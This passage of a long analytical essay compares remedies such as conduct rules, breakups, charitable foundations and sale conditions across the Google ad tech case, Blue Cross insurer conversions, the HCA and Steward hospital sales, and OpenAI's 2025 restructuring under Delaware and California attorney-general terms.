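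She was right that certainty is too much to ask, but a company's incentives also affect how much work a monitor has to do. AdX auctions take a fraction of a second, and publishers cannot see how DFP picks a winner. Grant Whitmore, who works for a publisher, compared the process to pachinko, a Japanese form of pinball, because he could see where the ball landed but not what it had hit on the way. The new disclosure rules should help, but Google will still write the software and know far more about it than the people checking it.

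A sale of AdX would not have solved everything either, because Google would still have owned AdWords, whose advertisers made AdX so valuable. Jay Friedman, an advertising executive who supported the sale, told the court that "all bets are off" if Google kept its ad server and tied other buying tools to it. So the government would have needed some conduct rules even if it had won the breakup. The rules Brinkema imposed on AdWords address the source of Google's power more directly than a sale of AdX would.

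### Appeals and the choice of remedy

Brinkema's most persuasive reason was speed. If Google appealed, a court would almost certainly suspend a forced sale until the appeal was over, because AdX would be hard to return to Google after a new owner had taken it apart. Conduct rules are easier to cancel, so they can start sooner. She suggested they would be quicker than a breakup followed by years of appeals, according to AdExchanger. Dunn had told her Google could implement them within 12 to 18 months, PPC Land reports.

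However, the speed of conduct rules was a reason to order them but did not justify refusing a sale. The government had asked for both, so she could have started the rules at once and ordered a sale to follow if it survived the appeal. The drawback is that Google would have had little reason to invest in AdX while it waited, and customers might have left.

If judges treat long appeals as a reason not to order a breakup, the companies that can afford the longest appeals will be the least likely to be broken up. Appeals can also delay conduct rules. In 2000 Jackson suspended his conduct rules for Microsoft along with the breakup, and Google's search appeal challenges the data-sharing requirement as well as the finding that it broke the law.

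Brinkema gave the two sides in the advertising case 30 days to write a final judgment together, and on October 2 they submitted a 41-page draft with their competing versions in square brackets. The government wants Google to open AdX to Prebid within six months, and Google wants twelve. Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months. The two sides also disagree about the monitor's powers and about who can get data. Brinkema had not signed the draft by October 6, when Rijo described it. Even if she signed it soon afterwards, some rules might not be working until early 2028, five years after the government sued.

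None of this will repay the publishers for the money they lost. The government wanted Google to put half its revenue from AdX and DFP into a fund, partly to help publishers with the cost of switching and partly to pay for running the published auction code, but Brinkema rejected that plan. Publishers including Gannett and the Daily Mail are seeking compensation in a separate lawsuit in New York. Google has asked the judge there to pause a scheduled trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The publishers say Google's appeal in the government's case is no reason to make them wait.

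## Nonprofit health insurers that became for-profit

In the 1990s, American states pursued nonprofit health insurers that had moved their business into for-profit companies. The main remedy was compensation, which played no part in the two Google cases. California and Missouri recovered large sums years after regulators had allowed the conversions, but neither state got its nonprofit insurer back. Maryland kept its insurer nonprofit by rejecting the conversion before it took effect.

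### How the business could leave the charity

Blue Cross plans began in Dallas in 1929, when Baylor University's hospital offered local teachers 21 days of care for $6 a year. As similar plans spread, many states gave them charitable status and exempted them from ordinary insurance law, according to *Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2013), a history by the advocacy group Consumer Reports. Nearly all the plans charged everyone in a community the same premium, whatever their age or health.

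Commercial insurers later attracted the healthiest customers with lower prices, and many Blue Cross plans began to price the same way. In 1994 their national association dropped its rule that members had to be nonprofits. Some plans then denied they had ever been charities.

When a charity changes its function, the courts' *cy pres* doctrine (from the Norman French for "as close as possible") requires that its assets serve a purpose close to the original one. An insurer that openly converted would therefore have to account for its whole value. But it could put off that question in four steps:

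1. The nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary.
2. It moved its profitable business into the subsidiary in return for shares.
3. Investors bought a minority of the shares.
4. The nonprofit kept its charter and a controlling stake.

The nonprofit had not formally converted, since it still existed and owned shares in place of the business. But the business now had to earn a return for investors, and nobody had committed the nonprofit's shares to a charitable use. The same managers often ran both organizations, so the people responsible for protecting the charity also had a stake in the company's growth.

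### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross of California proposed such a plan to the state's Department of Corporations in 1992. Its new subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, would take over virtually all its operations. The Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Stock Sale May Raise Record $400 Million* (1992) reported that these operations had 2.1 million members and about $2 billion in annual revenue. The nonprofit would keep a contract to process Medicare claims and about 300,000 other members, some of them in charitable programs. It would also hold 80 million WellPoint shares with ten votes each, giving it 98 percent of the vote. Leonard Schaeffer would chair both organizations.

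The department got Blue Cross to drop a stock option plan for managers. But it approved the restructuring in 1993 without requiring any payment to charity, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). That January, investors paid $517 million for nearly 20 percent of WellPoint. At that price, the shares the nonprofit kept were worth about $2.1 billion.

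In August 1993 Blue Cross agreed to give $100 million to charity over 20 years. At 7 percent interest, 20 annual payments of $5 million are worth only about $53 million at the start, or 2.5 percent of the value of those shares.

Gary Mendoza, the state's corporations commissioner, thought this was far too little. The state argued that Blue Cross was still tax-exempt and owed Californians the total value of its assets, including its WellPoint stake. In May 1994 Blue Cross offered a foundation 22.5 percent of that stake and promised to donate a further $100 million that year, according to *Blue Cross Says It Will Donate $100 Million* (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Mendoza welcomed the donations but treated them as an interim step.

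The next year WellPoint agreed to buy a competitor, Health Systems International, and Blue Cross planned to convert formally as part of the deal. Mendoza approved it in September 1995, along with a plan to give $3.2 billion to charity. The merger collapsed in December after the two chief executives fell out over who would run what. The charity plan had depended on the merger, but Mendoza insisted that Blue Cross still owed the money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off*. Phillip Isenberg, a state legislator, asked him and the attorney general to sue for it if necessary.

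Blue Cross converted in May 1996, more than three years after the share sale. WellPoint paid $10 in cash on each old share and exchanged every three old shares for two new ones. Blue Cross's 80 million shares therefore produced $800 million in cash and about 53.4 million new shares. The cash went to a new foundation, the California Endowment. A second new foundation, the California HealthCare Foundation, received the shares, plus $235 million for Blue Cross's remaining business and brand, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003). The agency studied WellPoint's history when the company tried to buy Maryland's plan.

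Governing's *Stinging the Blues* attributes much of the result to WellPoint's political mistakes. The company had insulted a leading legislator and annoyed the governor, though the magazine adds that the law was on Mendoza's side. It also helped that Blue Cross had kept its 80 percent stake, so the state could claim the shares without dividing any staff, offices or customers. As with the breakup of Standard Oil, the remedy changed who owned the shares but not the operations.

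### Missouri

In August 1994, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri moved about 80 percent of its business into a subsidiary, RightCHOICE Managed Care. Other shareholders acquired about a fifth of the new company. The state's insurance department approved the transfer, but later reviewed it and decided that it amounted to a conversion to for-profit status, for which the insurer owed the public compensation. Jay Angoff, the insurance director, claimed that the insurer had not disclosed everything relevant in 1994, according to Missouri Digital News.

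In May 1996 the plan sued to stop the state from acting against it, and the state countersued. That September a judge ruled for the plan. According to the plan's spokeswoman, he found that the department had specifically approved the subsidiary under the insurance laws. On December 30 the same judge ruled for the state under a different section of Missouri law on nonprofit health insurers, but he suspended his ruling while the plan appealed (*Court ruling against Missouri Blues hailed as warning to non-profits*).

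The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because an insurance department can confirm that a transfer meets the insurance rules without deciding whether a charity may use its assets that way. The first approval gave the plan a good argument but did not settle the charity question.

The plan lost in court again in March 1998. According to Managed Care (1998), Attorney General Jay Nixon argued that the plan had shifted as much as $500 million to RightCHOICE, which the plan denied. The two sides settled in September, and the plan agreed to give 15 million RightCHOICE shares to a new foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$150-Million Fund Planned for Missouri* valued the shares at $150 million or more.

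Carrying out the settlement took another two years. In early 1999, Robert Russell, a special master for the court, asked it to reopen the deal because the foundation would not receive the plan's full value (*Court official challenges plan to create foundation from dissolution of Missouri Blues*, 1999). The Missouri Supreme Court eventually ruled that the settlement did not need the lower court's approval, according to the law firm Lewis Rice, which represented the company. The deal closed on November 30, 2000, more than six years after the reorganization. The Missouri Foundation for Health received its shares, and the nonprofit insurer merged into a new for-profit RightCHOICE. WellPoint bought that company in January 2002.

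### What a foundation can replace

Both states obtained compensation, which has lasted better than many of the businesses that antitrust agencies have separated. The California Endowment still has more than $3 billion in assets. *Structuring Health Insurance Markets*, which summarizes a talk by Isenberg, reports that by December 1996 the United States had 81 foundations created by health-care conversions, which held $9.3 billion in total.

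But a foundation makes grants, while an insurer decides whom to cover and at what price. The Maryland Insurance Administration hired a consulting firm, LECG, to study how such foundations spent their money. About two thirds of their grants went to organizations that provide health care. They seldom subsidized insurance because they were too small to make much difference. LECG found that even the largest gave away no more than $50 million a year. Governing gives a higher figure for California, more than $600 million from the two foundations in their first few years, but that is still small compared with the $2 billion a year that WellPoint was already collecting in 1992.

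The Blue Cross plans may have had little charitable character left to lose. Sylvia Law, a law professor who wrote a book about the plans, told Governing that competition had made it impossible for them to survive "unless they became like the rest of the market". If she is right, forcing WellPoint to become a nonprofit again would have restored its legal form but not equal premiums for everyone. The state would also have had to buy out the investors who owned a fifth of the company.

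### Putting a price on a charity

A nonprofit has no shares, so it has no market price until somebody offers to buy it, and an insider can take advantage of that. In 1991 the board of Health Net, a California nonprofit health plan, sold it for $127 million to a group that included the board's chairman. The investment bank Salomon Brothers had valued it at $250 million to $300 million.

Maryland's regulator hired the investment firm Blackstone to value its own Blue Cross plan, CareFirst, which WellPoint had agreed to buy. In August 2002 Blackstone used four methods:

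| Method | How it works | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted cash flow | Adds up the cash the company should generate, counting later years for less | $1.35–1.75 billion |
| Cash flow plus savings | Adds half of the gains WellPoint expected from the merger | $1.68–2.25 billion |
| Similar public companies | Applies their share-price ratios, plus 20–30 percent for control | $1.38–1.89 billion |
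| Earlier takeovers | Applies the prices paid for similar insurers | $1.5–1.8 billion |

The highest estimate is two thirds above the lowest, so honest valuers can reach very different figures. An auction can narrow the range if bidders compete. In Colorado, the insurer Anthem first offered $100 million for the charitable assets of the state's Blue Cross plan and later matched a competing bid of $155 million. Anthem might have had to pay more, but it had already signed a contract that charged the plan large fees for withdrawing, which discouraged other buyers.

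The date of a valuation matters as much as the method. When Blackstone valued CareFirst again in February 2003, investors were paying 13.3 times expected annual earnings for publicly traded Blue Cross companies, down from about 17.1 times the previous August. CareFirst's own forecasts had also fallen. Blackstone's final range was $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion.

Missouri shows how much a state can gain or lose by its choice of date. The 15 million shares in the settlement were worth about $150 million in 1998 and about $400 million by the time Governing wrote about them. WellPoint then paid about $1.45 billion for all of RightCHOICE. At that price, the settlement shares would have been worth nearly $1.2 billion if they still made up about 80 percent of the company and the foundation had sold none of them.

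If Missouri had accepted $150 million in cash in 1998, RightCHOICE's other owners would have received most of that gain. The foundation did better because it took shares, as OpenAI's foundation later did. Shares were still risky, since a fall like the one in 2002 would have badly hurt a foundation with most of its money in one insurer. The later price also doesn't prove that the 1998 settlement was too low, because a buyer pays extra for control and RightCHOICE may have improved in the meantime. But a charity that still owns the shares has a good claim to their growth in value as well.

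A state can safely wait only while the assets remain within its reach. Nevada's Blue Cross plan joined Colorado's in 1996, and Nevada's regulators did not value the plan before its assets left the state. When the Colorado plan later converted, Nevada had no right to a share, though it received $1.5 million for a children's health foundation.

### CareFirst: stopped in advance

CareFirst, which covered Maryland, Delaware and the Washington, D.C. area, applied in January 2002 to convert to a for-profit company and be bought by WellPoint. Maryland law already barred the insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, from approving a conversion unless it was in the public interest, the charity received fair value and no executive profited from the deal. While he reviewed the application, legislators also required WellPoint to pay entirely in cash and banned bonuses that depended on the sale, according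 to California Healthline's *Maryland Legislators OK 'Strict Conditions' for Carefirst/WellPoint Deal*.

Larsen's staff and advisers took more than 100 hours of testimony and went through 85,000 pages of documents. He refused the application on March 5, 2003. Under the conversion law, either of his first two reasons would have been enough:

- **Price.** WellPoint's final offer of $1.37 billion was at least $80 million below Blackstone's range.
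- **Bonuses.** The original deal included $68 million for executives, which WellPoint admitted it would otherwise have paid for the company. The revised deal replaced this with "retention" bonuses that Larsen considered just as illegal.
- **The board's conduct.** CareFirst's directors hardly discussed what giving up nonprofit status would mean for its mission of providing care at "minimum cost and expense".
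- **Need.** CareFirst said it needed more capital to compete, but it was financially healthy and already had almost three times the market share of its nearest competitor in Maryland.

The low price came partly from the way CareFirst ran the auction. Trigon, a Virginia insurer, began with the higher bid. CareFirst encouraged WellPoint to match it but never asked Trigon to go higher. It also spent months negotiating over board seats, executive pay and its chief executive's future role. CareFirst's bankers advised that the price was fair, and most of the $13 million they stood to earn depended on their reaching that conclusion. The chief executive said CareFirst was relying on regulators to make sure the price was right. Larsen replied that a valuation can reveal a bad price but cannot show what two competing buyers would have paid.

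He had less evidence about how the deal would affect patients, because WellPoint refused to show him how it set premiums and chose whom to insure. But the companies had to prove that the deal met the law, so he could count the missing information against them. In the Microsoft case, uncertainty about what would have happened instead helped the company avoid a breakup. A state that reviews a conversion in advance can make the company produce the evidence, whereas Missouri spent years in court over a transfer it had already approved.

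WellPoint decided not to appeal, according to ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal* (2003). CareFirst remained a nonprofit, but Larsen thought it had already been behaving like a for-profit company. It had closed a health plan called FreeState and made the members reapply with medical checks, which pushed several thousand of them into the state's program for high-risk patients. His refusal of the deal could not reverse that. Two months later, Maryland passed a law that replaced ten of CareFirst's directors and reaffirmed its nonprofit mission. The national Blue Cross association sued to take away the company's brand, then settled in June (KFF Health News' *Judge Approves Agreement Allowing CareFirst To Continue To Use Blue Cross*).

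### Premiums after conversion

Larsen could only infer that WellPoint might make insurance less affordable. *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit* (Dafny, 2019) tested this kind of prediction on Blue Cross conversions that covered 28 local markets in 11 states. Conversions are useful for this because they change an insurer's ownership while its customers and competitors stay the same at first. In an earlier version of the study, Dafny and Subramaniam Ramanarayanan used data on employers' health plans from 1997 to 2009, according to The Incidental Economist's *For- vs. not-for-profit insurers*.

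That version found no significant effect on average premiums or on the share of people without insurance. But where the converting plan had a large share of the market, premiums rose, and the 2019 paper found that the plan's competitors raised theirs too. More people in those markets also enrolled in Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. Dafny thinks some families may have switched to Medicaid from private insurance.

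In an earlier study, summarized in the Milbank Memorial Fund's *In This Issue*, however, Hall and Conover found little evidence that converted plans had raised prices faster than the general trend. Doctors and hospitals had suffered most, because the plans demanded large discounts from them. Hall and Conover looked for harm across whole states, so they could have missed price increases in markets that a single plan dominated.

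Dafny's result makes Larsen's caution look reasonable. Of the 12 states that LECG reviewed, only Maryland and Missouri had Blue Cross plans with more than 40 percent of the market. If the conversion did raise premiums in Missouri, the settlement did little for the employers and workers who paid them, because its foundation was meant to help people with little or no insurance.

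## Nonprofit hospitals sold to for-profit owners

The Blue Cross conversions created charitable foundations. When a nonprofit hospital system sells to a for-profit company, regulators usually also want the buyer to make promises about the hospitals. If the buyer keeps those promises, the state has less reason to undo the sale later.

HCA, the country's largest for-profit hospital chain, bought Health Midwest in Kansas City in 2003 and fell behind on its promised spending. A foundation recovered about $160 million nearly 14 years after the sale. In Massachusetts, the private equity firm Cerberus bought Caritas Christi in 2010 through a new company, Steward Health Care. Steward sold the land under the hospitals after its main promises had expired, and went bankrupt in 2024.

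### What buyers promise

In most of these deals, the buyer agrees to spend a fixed sum on buildings and equipment that the nonprofit could no longer afford, to continue charity care (free or cheap treatment for people who cannot pay), and to keep hospitals and certain services open. The attorney general or a monitor checks whether the buyer keeps these promises. Most of them have an end date, because few buyers would agree to run a loss-making hospital forever.

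These are conduct rules, but the buyer accepts them while the state can still block the sale. State attorneys general took the same approach to OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

### Health Midwest and the $450 million promise

In 2002 Health Midwest's board decided it could not raise enough money to maintain and expand its hospitals. That November, HCA agreed to pay $1.125 billion for nine hospitals and other assets. It also promised to spend $300 million on capital projects in the first two years and $50 million in each of the next three, and to pay the difference if it missed a target. Separately, HCA promised at least $653 million in charity and uncompensated care over ten years, according to KCUR's *HCA Midwest Health To Pay Additional $15M* (2015).

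Four days after signing the contract, Health Midwest sued the attorneys general of Missouri and Kansas over their claim to control the proceeds. It settled with both, and the sale closed in March 2003. A new Missouri foundation, now called Health Forward, was to receive 80 percent of the net proceeds, and a Kansas foundation the rest.

It was less clear who could make HCA keep its promises. Health Midwest had signed the contract but planned to dissolve. Missouri's attorney general had reserved the right to enforce the contract, but the foundation brought the suit, in October 2009. HCA replied that the foundation had taken on Health Midwest's duties under the contract but not its rights.

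A document the foundation signed in 2004 partly supported HCA, because it said the foundation was not acquiring Health Midwest's rights. But it also allowed each party to seek specific performance, a court order to do what a contract requires. The Missouri Court of Appeals held in *Health Care Foundation of Greater Kansas City, Missouri v. HM Acquisition, LLC* (2017) that this clause was enough to let the foundation sue. Without it, the foundation might have had to persuade the attorney general or a nearly defunct charity to sue.

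The next dispute was over what counted as spending. HCA had built two new hospitals, in Lee's Summit and Independence, and closed three of the old ones. The trial judge ruled in 2013 that only money spent on the hospitals HCA had bought counted toward the $450 million. He also refused to count sums that HCA had merely told Health Midwest it intended to spend. A court-appointed special master then oversaw a review of the accounts, and the judge entered a final judgment in December 2015.

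The appeals court disagreed about the new hospitals because the contract measured capital spending by HCA's own accounting policies, which counted new construction. On that basis, HCA had spent more than $450 million within five years. It still lost because the court treated each deadline as a separate promise.

| | Trial court, December 2015 | Appeals court, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed spending | $239.4 million | $165.7 million |
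| Interest up to the judgment | $167.1 million | None |
| Legal fees and costs | $27.2 million, including interest | $22.3 million |
| Total | $433.7 million | $188.1 million |

The whole $165.7 million was for a shortfall in the first two years, when HCA had earned credit for only about $134 million of the promised $300 million. HCA called this an unlawful penalty because it had eventually spent the full amount. The court answered that early investment was part of what Health Midwest had received in exchange for its hospitals.

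The two sides settled by the end of the month. Health Forward said it would receive roughly $160 million after legal fees, or $175 million including an earlier settlement over charity care. KCUR's *Kansas City Health Care Foundation, HCA Settle Litigation For $160 Million* (2017) put the total at about $173.5 million.

The promise was enforceable because it specified amounts, dates, and the payment due if they were missed. HCA, a large and solvent company, had also guaranteed its subsidiary's obligations. Even so, the money arrived a decade late and went into an endowment for health grants rather than to the hospital improvements HCA had delayed.

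### Why Massachusetts let Caritas go

Caritas Christi was a Catholic system with six hospitals in eastern Massachusetts and about 12,000 employees. To sell to a for-profit company, it had to show under state law that continuing as a charity was impossible or impracticable. It was not enough that the new owner might run it better.

Massachusetts Attorney General Martha Coakley's *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010) describes Caritas Christi as a hospital system that was losing patients and putting off repairs. Between 2005 and 2009, its patient discharges fell by about 9 percent, while discharges statewide rose by nearly 4 percent. Its pension plans were about $275 million short, and the federal government did not insure the largest of them.

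In 2009 the consulting firm Navigant modelled five possible futures for Caritas. In four of them, the hospital system broke the terms of its loans within a year and ran out of cash in about three years. Managers considered the fifth unrealistic because it assumed that they would neither catch up on repairs nor invest in recruiting doctors.

Caritas had also looked for a nonprofit buyer. Two national Catholic systems, Ascension and Catholic Health Initiatives, turned it down in 2007. Partners HealthCare, the largest system in Massachusetts, might have had the money, but Caritas was the second largest, and its board was advised that a merger would raise serious competition problems.

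Coakley concluded that without the sale, at least one hospital would probably close and the pensions of 13,000 current and former employees would remain at risk. That is a good defence of her decision, though much of the evidence came from consultants hired by Caritas or the archdiocese. Her office did hire its own firm to check the finances.

Steward valued its purchase at $495 million, made up of paying off Caritas's debts and taking over its pension and other liabilities. Unlike the sale of Health Midwest, the deal created no large foundation. Caritas's financial weakness, which justified the sale, also left little compensation to collect. Coakley rejected calls for a foundation, partly because a system valuable enough to fund one would have struggled to prove that it could not survive.

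### Conditions that expired

The sale took effect on November 6, 2010. Its main conditions were:

| Steward's promise | Duration |
|---|---|
| Spend or commit $400 million on capital projects, or give the shortfall to charity | Four years |
| Keep all six hospitals open | Three years, then two more with exceptions |
| Not sell the system or any hospital, go public, or borrow to pay its owners | Three years |
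| Pay $1.5 million for state monitoring and cooperate with it | Five years |
| Continue charity care of about $37 million a year | No end date given |

In the fourth and fifth years, Steward could close a hospital only if it had lost money for two years in a row, and only after an 18-month review and six months' notice.

Members of the public had asked for longer terms, including ten years for keeping hospitals open and seven for the ban on a sale. Coakley refused, arguing that supporting one or two weak hospitals could endanger the whole system and that longer promises would make Steward want to reduce its other commitments. Nonprofit and public owners had closed hospitals in the state over the previous 20 years, so she saw no basis for stricter limits on a for-profit owner.

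These points were sensible about closures, because a state cannot make an empty hospital viable by forbidding its owner to shut it. They were less convincing about the ban on sales and on borrowing to pay the owners, because Steward could have kept that promise for ten years without treating any patients at a loss.

The attorney general had clearer enforcement powers than the foundation in Kansas City did. She could ask a court to order Steward to comply, without having to show that money would be an inadequate remedy. But Steward's own subsidiaries guaranteed its promises. Cerberus had no legal obligation to support Steward, and Coakley relied on Cerberus's "strong interest in protecting its investment".

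That interest weakened in 2016. Medical Properties Trust, which owns hospital buildings and rents them to operators, announced a $1.25 billion deal with Steward covering nine Massachusetts hospitals. It bought some of the properties and lent against others. The money let Steward repay Cerberus's investment and expand into other states, but the deal left the hospitals with large payments to a landlord.

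By then, the ban on selling hospitals had ended almost three years earlier. The ban covered sales of "all or substantially all" of a hospital's assets, so it might well have stopped the deal if it had still applied. The monitoring had ended in November 2015. In an early report, the Massachusetts Attorney General had found that Steward was "striving to meet its stated objective" but warned that one year of results could not support a prediction.

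### Bankruptcy and the seizure of St. Elizabeth's

Steward filed for bankruptcy on May 6, 2024, and tried to sell all 31 of its hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Massachusetts seizes Steward hospital to prevent closure*. Its court filings listed about $9 billion in liabilities, most of it future rent.

Two Massachusetts hospitals closed that August, Carney in Boston and Nashoba Valley in Ayer. Steward had bought Carney as part of Caritas and Nashoba Valley separately. Its promise to keep Carney open had expired almost nine years earlier.

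The state arranged for other operators to take over the remaining hospitals. St. Elizabeth's in Boston was the hardest to transfer because several companies had a claim on it. Medical Properties Trust and the investment firm Macquarie had owned the property, and Apollo Global Management had lent them money against it in 2022, according to the trade newspaper Banker & Tradesman.

Governor Maura Healey decided to use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. On August 16 the state offered $4.5 million, which Healey called fair market value (GBH, 2024). The Apollo company that controlled the property refused, saying that the property was assessed at over $200 million and that one year's property tax came to $5.1 million, more than the offer (WBUR, *St. Elizabeth's landlord rejects eminent domain bid; Healey responds 'stop playing games'*, 2024).

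Neither figure establishes what the hospital was worth. Tax assessors do not necessarily lower a building's value because its only likely tenant is a struggling hospital. But the state's offer was far below even the city's valuation of the land alone, which GBH reported as almost $51 million.

The state seized the hospital on September 27, and Boston Medical Center, a nonprofit, was due to take over operations (Associated Press' *Massachusetts governor says a hospital was seized through eminent domain* (2024)). Apollo had already sued through a company called St. Elizabeth LLC. The local news site Universal Hub found that the company filed the lawsuit on September 4, the same day property records showed a $230 million transfer of the hospital to Apollo.

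The company asked the court to stop the takeover as unconstitutional, according to WBUR's *St. Elizabeth's Medical Center's property owner sues state over eminent domain taking* (2024). It argued that the state constitution forbids giving public money to private hospitals and that Healey needed the legislature's approval. The first argument challenged the central part of the state's plan, which was to take the property from one private owner and hand the hospital to another. Healey's office argued that closing the hospital would leave patients without emergency, maternity and psychiatric care.

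### Why the state could not restore Caritas

Nonprofits took over most of the former Caritas hospitals that were still open. *Mortgage lender declines Massachusetts $4.5M offer for Steward hospital* (Becker's Hospital Review, August 2024) listed Lifespan as the planned operator of St. Anne's, Boston Medical Center for Good Samaritan, and Lawrence General for Holy Family. In legal form, this return to nonprofit ownership came closer to undoing a conversion than anything that happened to the Blue Cross plans of California or Missouri.

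But it did not bring back Caritas. The 2010 agreements had provided for dissolving the old charity, and its employees had moved to Steward. Fourteen years later, no board or central staff remained to take the hospitals back, and different organizations took them over one at a time. To rebuild a single system, the state would have had to buy the properties from their new owners, keep Steward's debts from transferring with the hospitals, and persuade a nonprofit to run them. Even without rebuilding the system, the state expected to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to keep Steward's hospitals running, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *State sued over St. Elizabeth’s property-taking*.

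Only the property was left of Norwood Hospital when Steward collapsed, because a flood had closed it in 2020 and its patients and staff had long since gone elsewhere. The landlord, Medical Properties Trust, took over the rebuilding and finished the outer shell but could not find an operator to rent it. Sullivan (2026) reports in *DCAMM “monitoring” Norwood Hospital* that, according to local politicians, a sale to Mass General Brigham, the state's largest hospital system, fell through when the landlord almost doubled its price.

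Massachusetts legislators passed a bill in the summer of 2026 to take the Norwood Hospital site by eminent domain, which put pressure on the landlord to make a deal first (Banker & Tradesman's *Lawmakers OK Bill to Take Norwood Hospital by Eminent Domain* (2026)). Under the law, the state's property agency "shall" take the land if legislators provide the money, but it may wait if a sale to a hospital operator looks close. Sullivan reports that by November 12 the agency had not begun the process and said it had no deadline. After a taking, an operator would still need an estimated 18 months to equip the building.

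In Steward's defense, Caritas was already failing. It might have run out of money by about 2012, and Carney stayed open for 12 years after that. But Caritas's weakness explains the 2010 sale better than the 2024 bankruptcy. Coakley's review noted that Steward would begin "essentially debt-free", saving about $70 million a year in debt and pension costs. Steward later chose to take on new obligations, and by then the state had no condition left that could stop it.

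### What happens to patients

Steward is an extreme case, and most hospital conversions do not end in bankruptcy. The best broad study, *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014), compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not convert. It measured how each group's results changed from the two years before the conversion to the two years after.

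Joynt and colleagues found that profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership, compared with 0.4 points at hospitals that did not. Changes in death rates among Medicare patients did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study also did not find that converted hospitals had started to avoid poor or minority patients. This is good evidence against the claim that a for-profit owner quickly makes care deadlier.

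Many sale conditions are still in force after two years, though, so the researchers' results may partly reflect hospitals whose new owners were still bound by promises. A two-year follow-up of Caritas would have ended before its ban on sales expired and four years before the land deal.

Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition*, compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 others, for up to three years after the purchase. Complications that patients acquired in the hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by about 25 percent relative to the other hospitals, or an extra 4.6 cases per 10,000 stays. Deaths in the hospital did not rise, but the purchased hospitals began to treat somewhat younger patients and transfer more of them elsewhere.

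This second result is closer to what happened in Massachusetts, because Cerberus was a private equity firm. But not all the hospitals in the study had been nonprofits, so the result is better evidence about private equity ownership than about conversion from nonprofit to for-profit.

### What Massachusetts changed

In January 2025 Healey signed a law in direct response to Steward. It gave the state's Health Policy Commission, which monitors medical costs, more power to review deals involving private equity firms and companies that own medical property. It also exposed investors to liability if they know that a health-care business they own has defrauded the state and fail to report it.

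The provision of the law that most directly addresses the 2016 deal bans licensing a hospital that rents its main campus from a real estate investment trust, such as Medical Properties Trust. Unlike the conditions on Caritas, the ban does not expire and applies to every hospital owner. But it exempts leases already in place in the spring of 2024, because cancelling them would have meant finding new owners for working hospitals.

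The commission can also demand information from the parties for five years after a deal. Steward was also monitored for five years, and it sold the land in the sixth year.

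## OpenAI's restructuring and the lawsuit to undo it

Massachusetts obtained Steward's promises before the Caritas sale closed, but most of them expired within five years. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California also negotiated terms in advance, when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more ordinary company. Those terms have no end date. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, separately asked a federal court to undo the change. The court dismissed his case in May 2026 because he had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity.

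### From research charity to public benefit corporation

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, a form of AI more capable than people, would benefit all of humanity. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by the law professors Murray and Andhov (2026), explains that Altman created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because training advanced models was extremely expensive. The subsidiary capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion early on and more than $13 billion over time.

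The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary. In November 2023 it fired Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in his candor. Microsoft and the employees objected, Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left.

OpenAI's next plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped the plan in 2025 under pressure from the two attorneys general, and on October 28 it completed a different restructuring. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new corporation. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and other investors and employees held the remaining 47 percent.

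The new shares have no cap on returns, so the Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the old cap in exchange for a fixed share of the whole company. It can control the company with only a 26 percent stake because its "Class N" shares give it the sole right to appoint directors.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so both states supervise its nonprofit. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in this case means all of humanity. She opened her review in October 2024, more than a year before the restructuring took effect. She hired her own financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

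Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. Her announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contain these main terms:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs its written approval to change the mission or sell major assets.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
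- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, must not sit on the company's board.
- The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in its own special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.
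- OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission every year.

Jennings is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Bonta can take disputes to a state court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. He keeps all his existing powers over charities. His decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing material, so he would have grounds to reopen the matter if OpenAI had misled him.

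The terms will be harder to enforce than HCA's spending promises in Kansas City because many of them are vague. For example, OpenAI must "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, but a judge would struggle to say how much is enough. The 21 days give Bonta time to go to court, but the agreement does not give him a veto.

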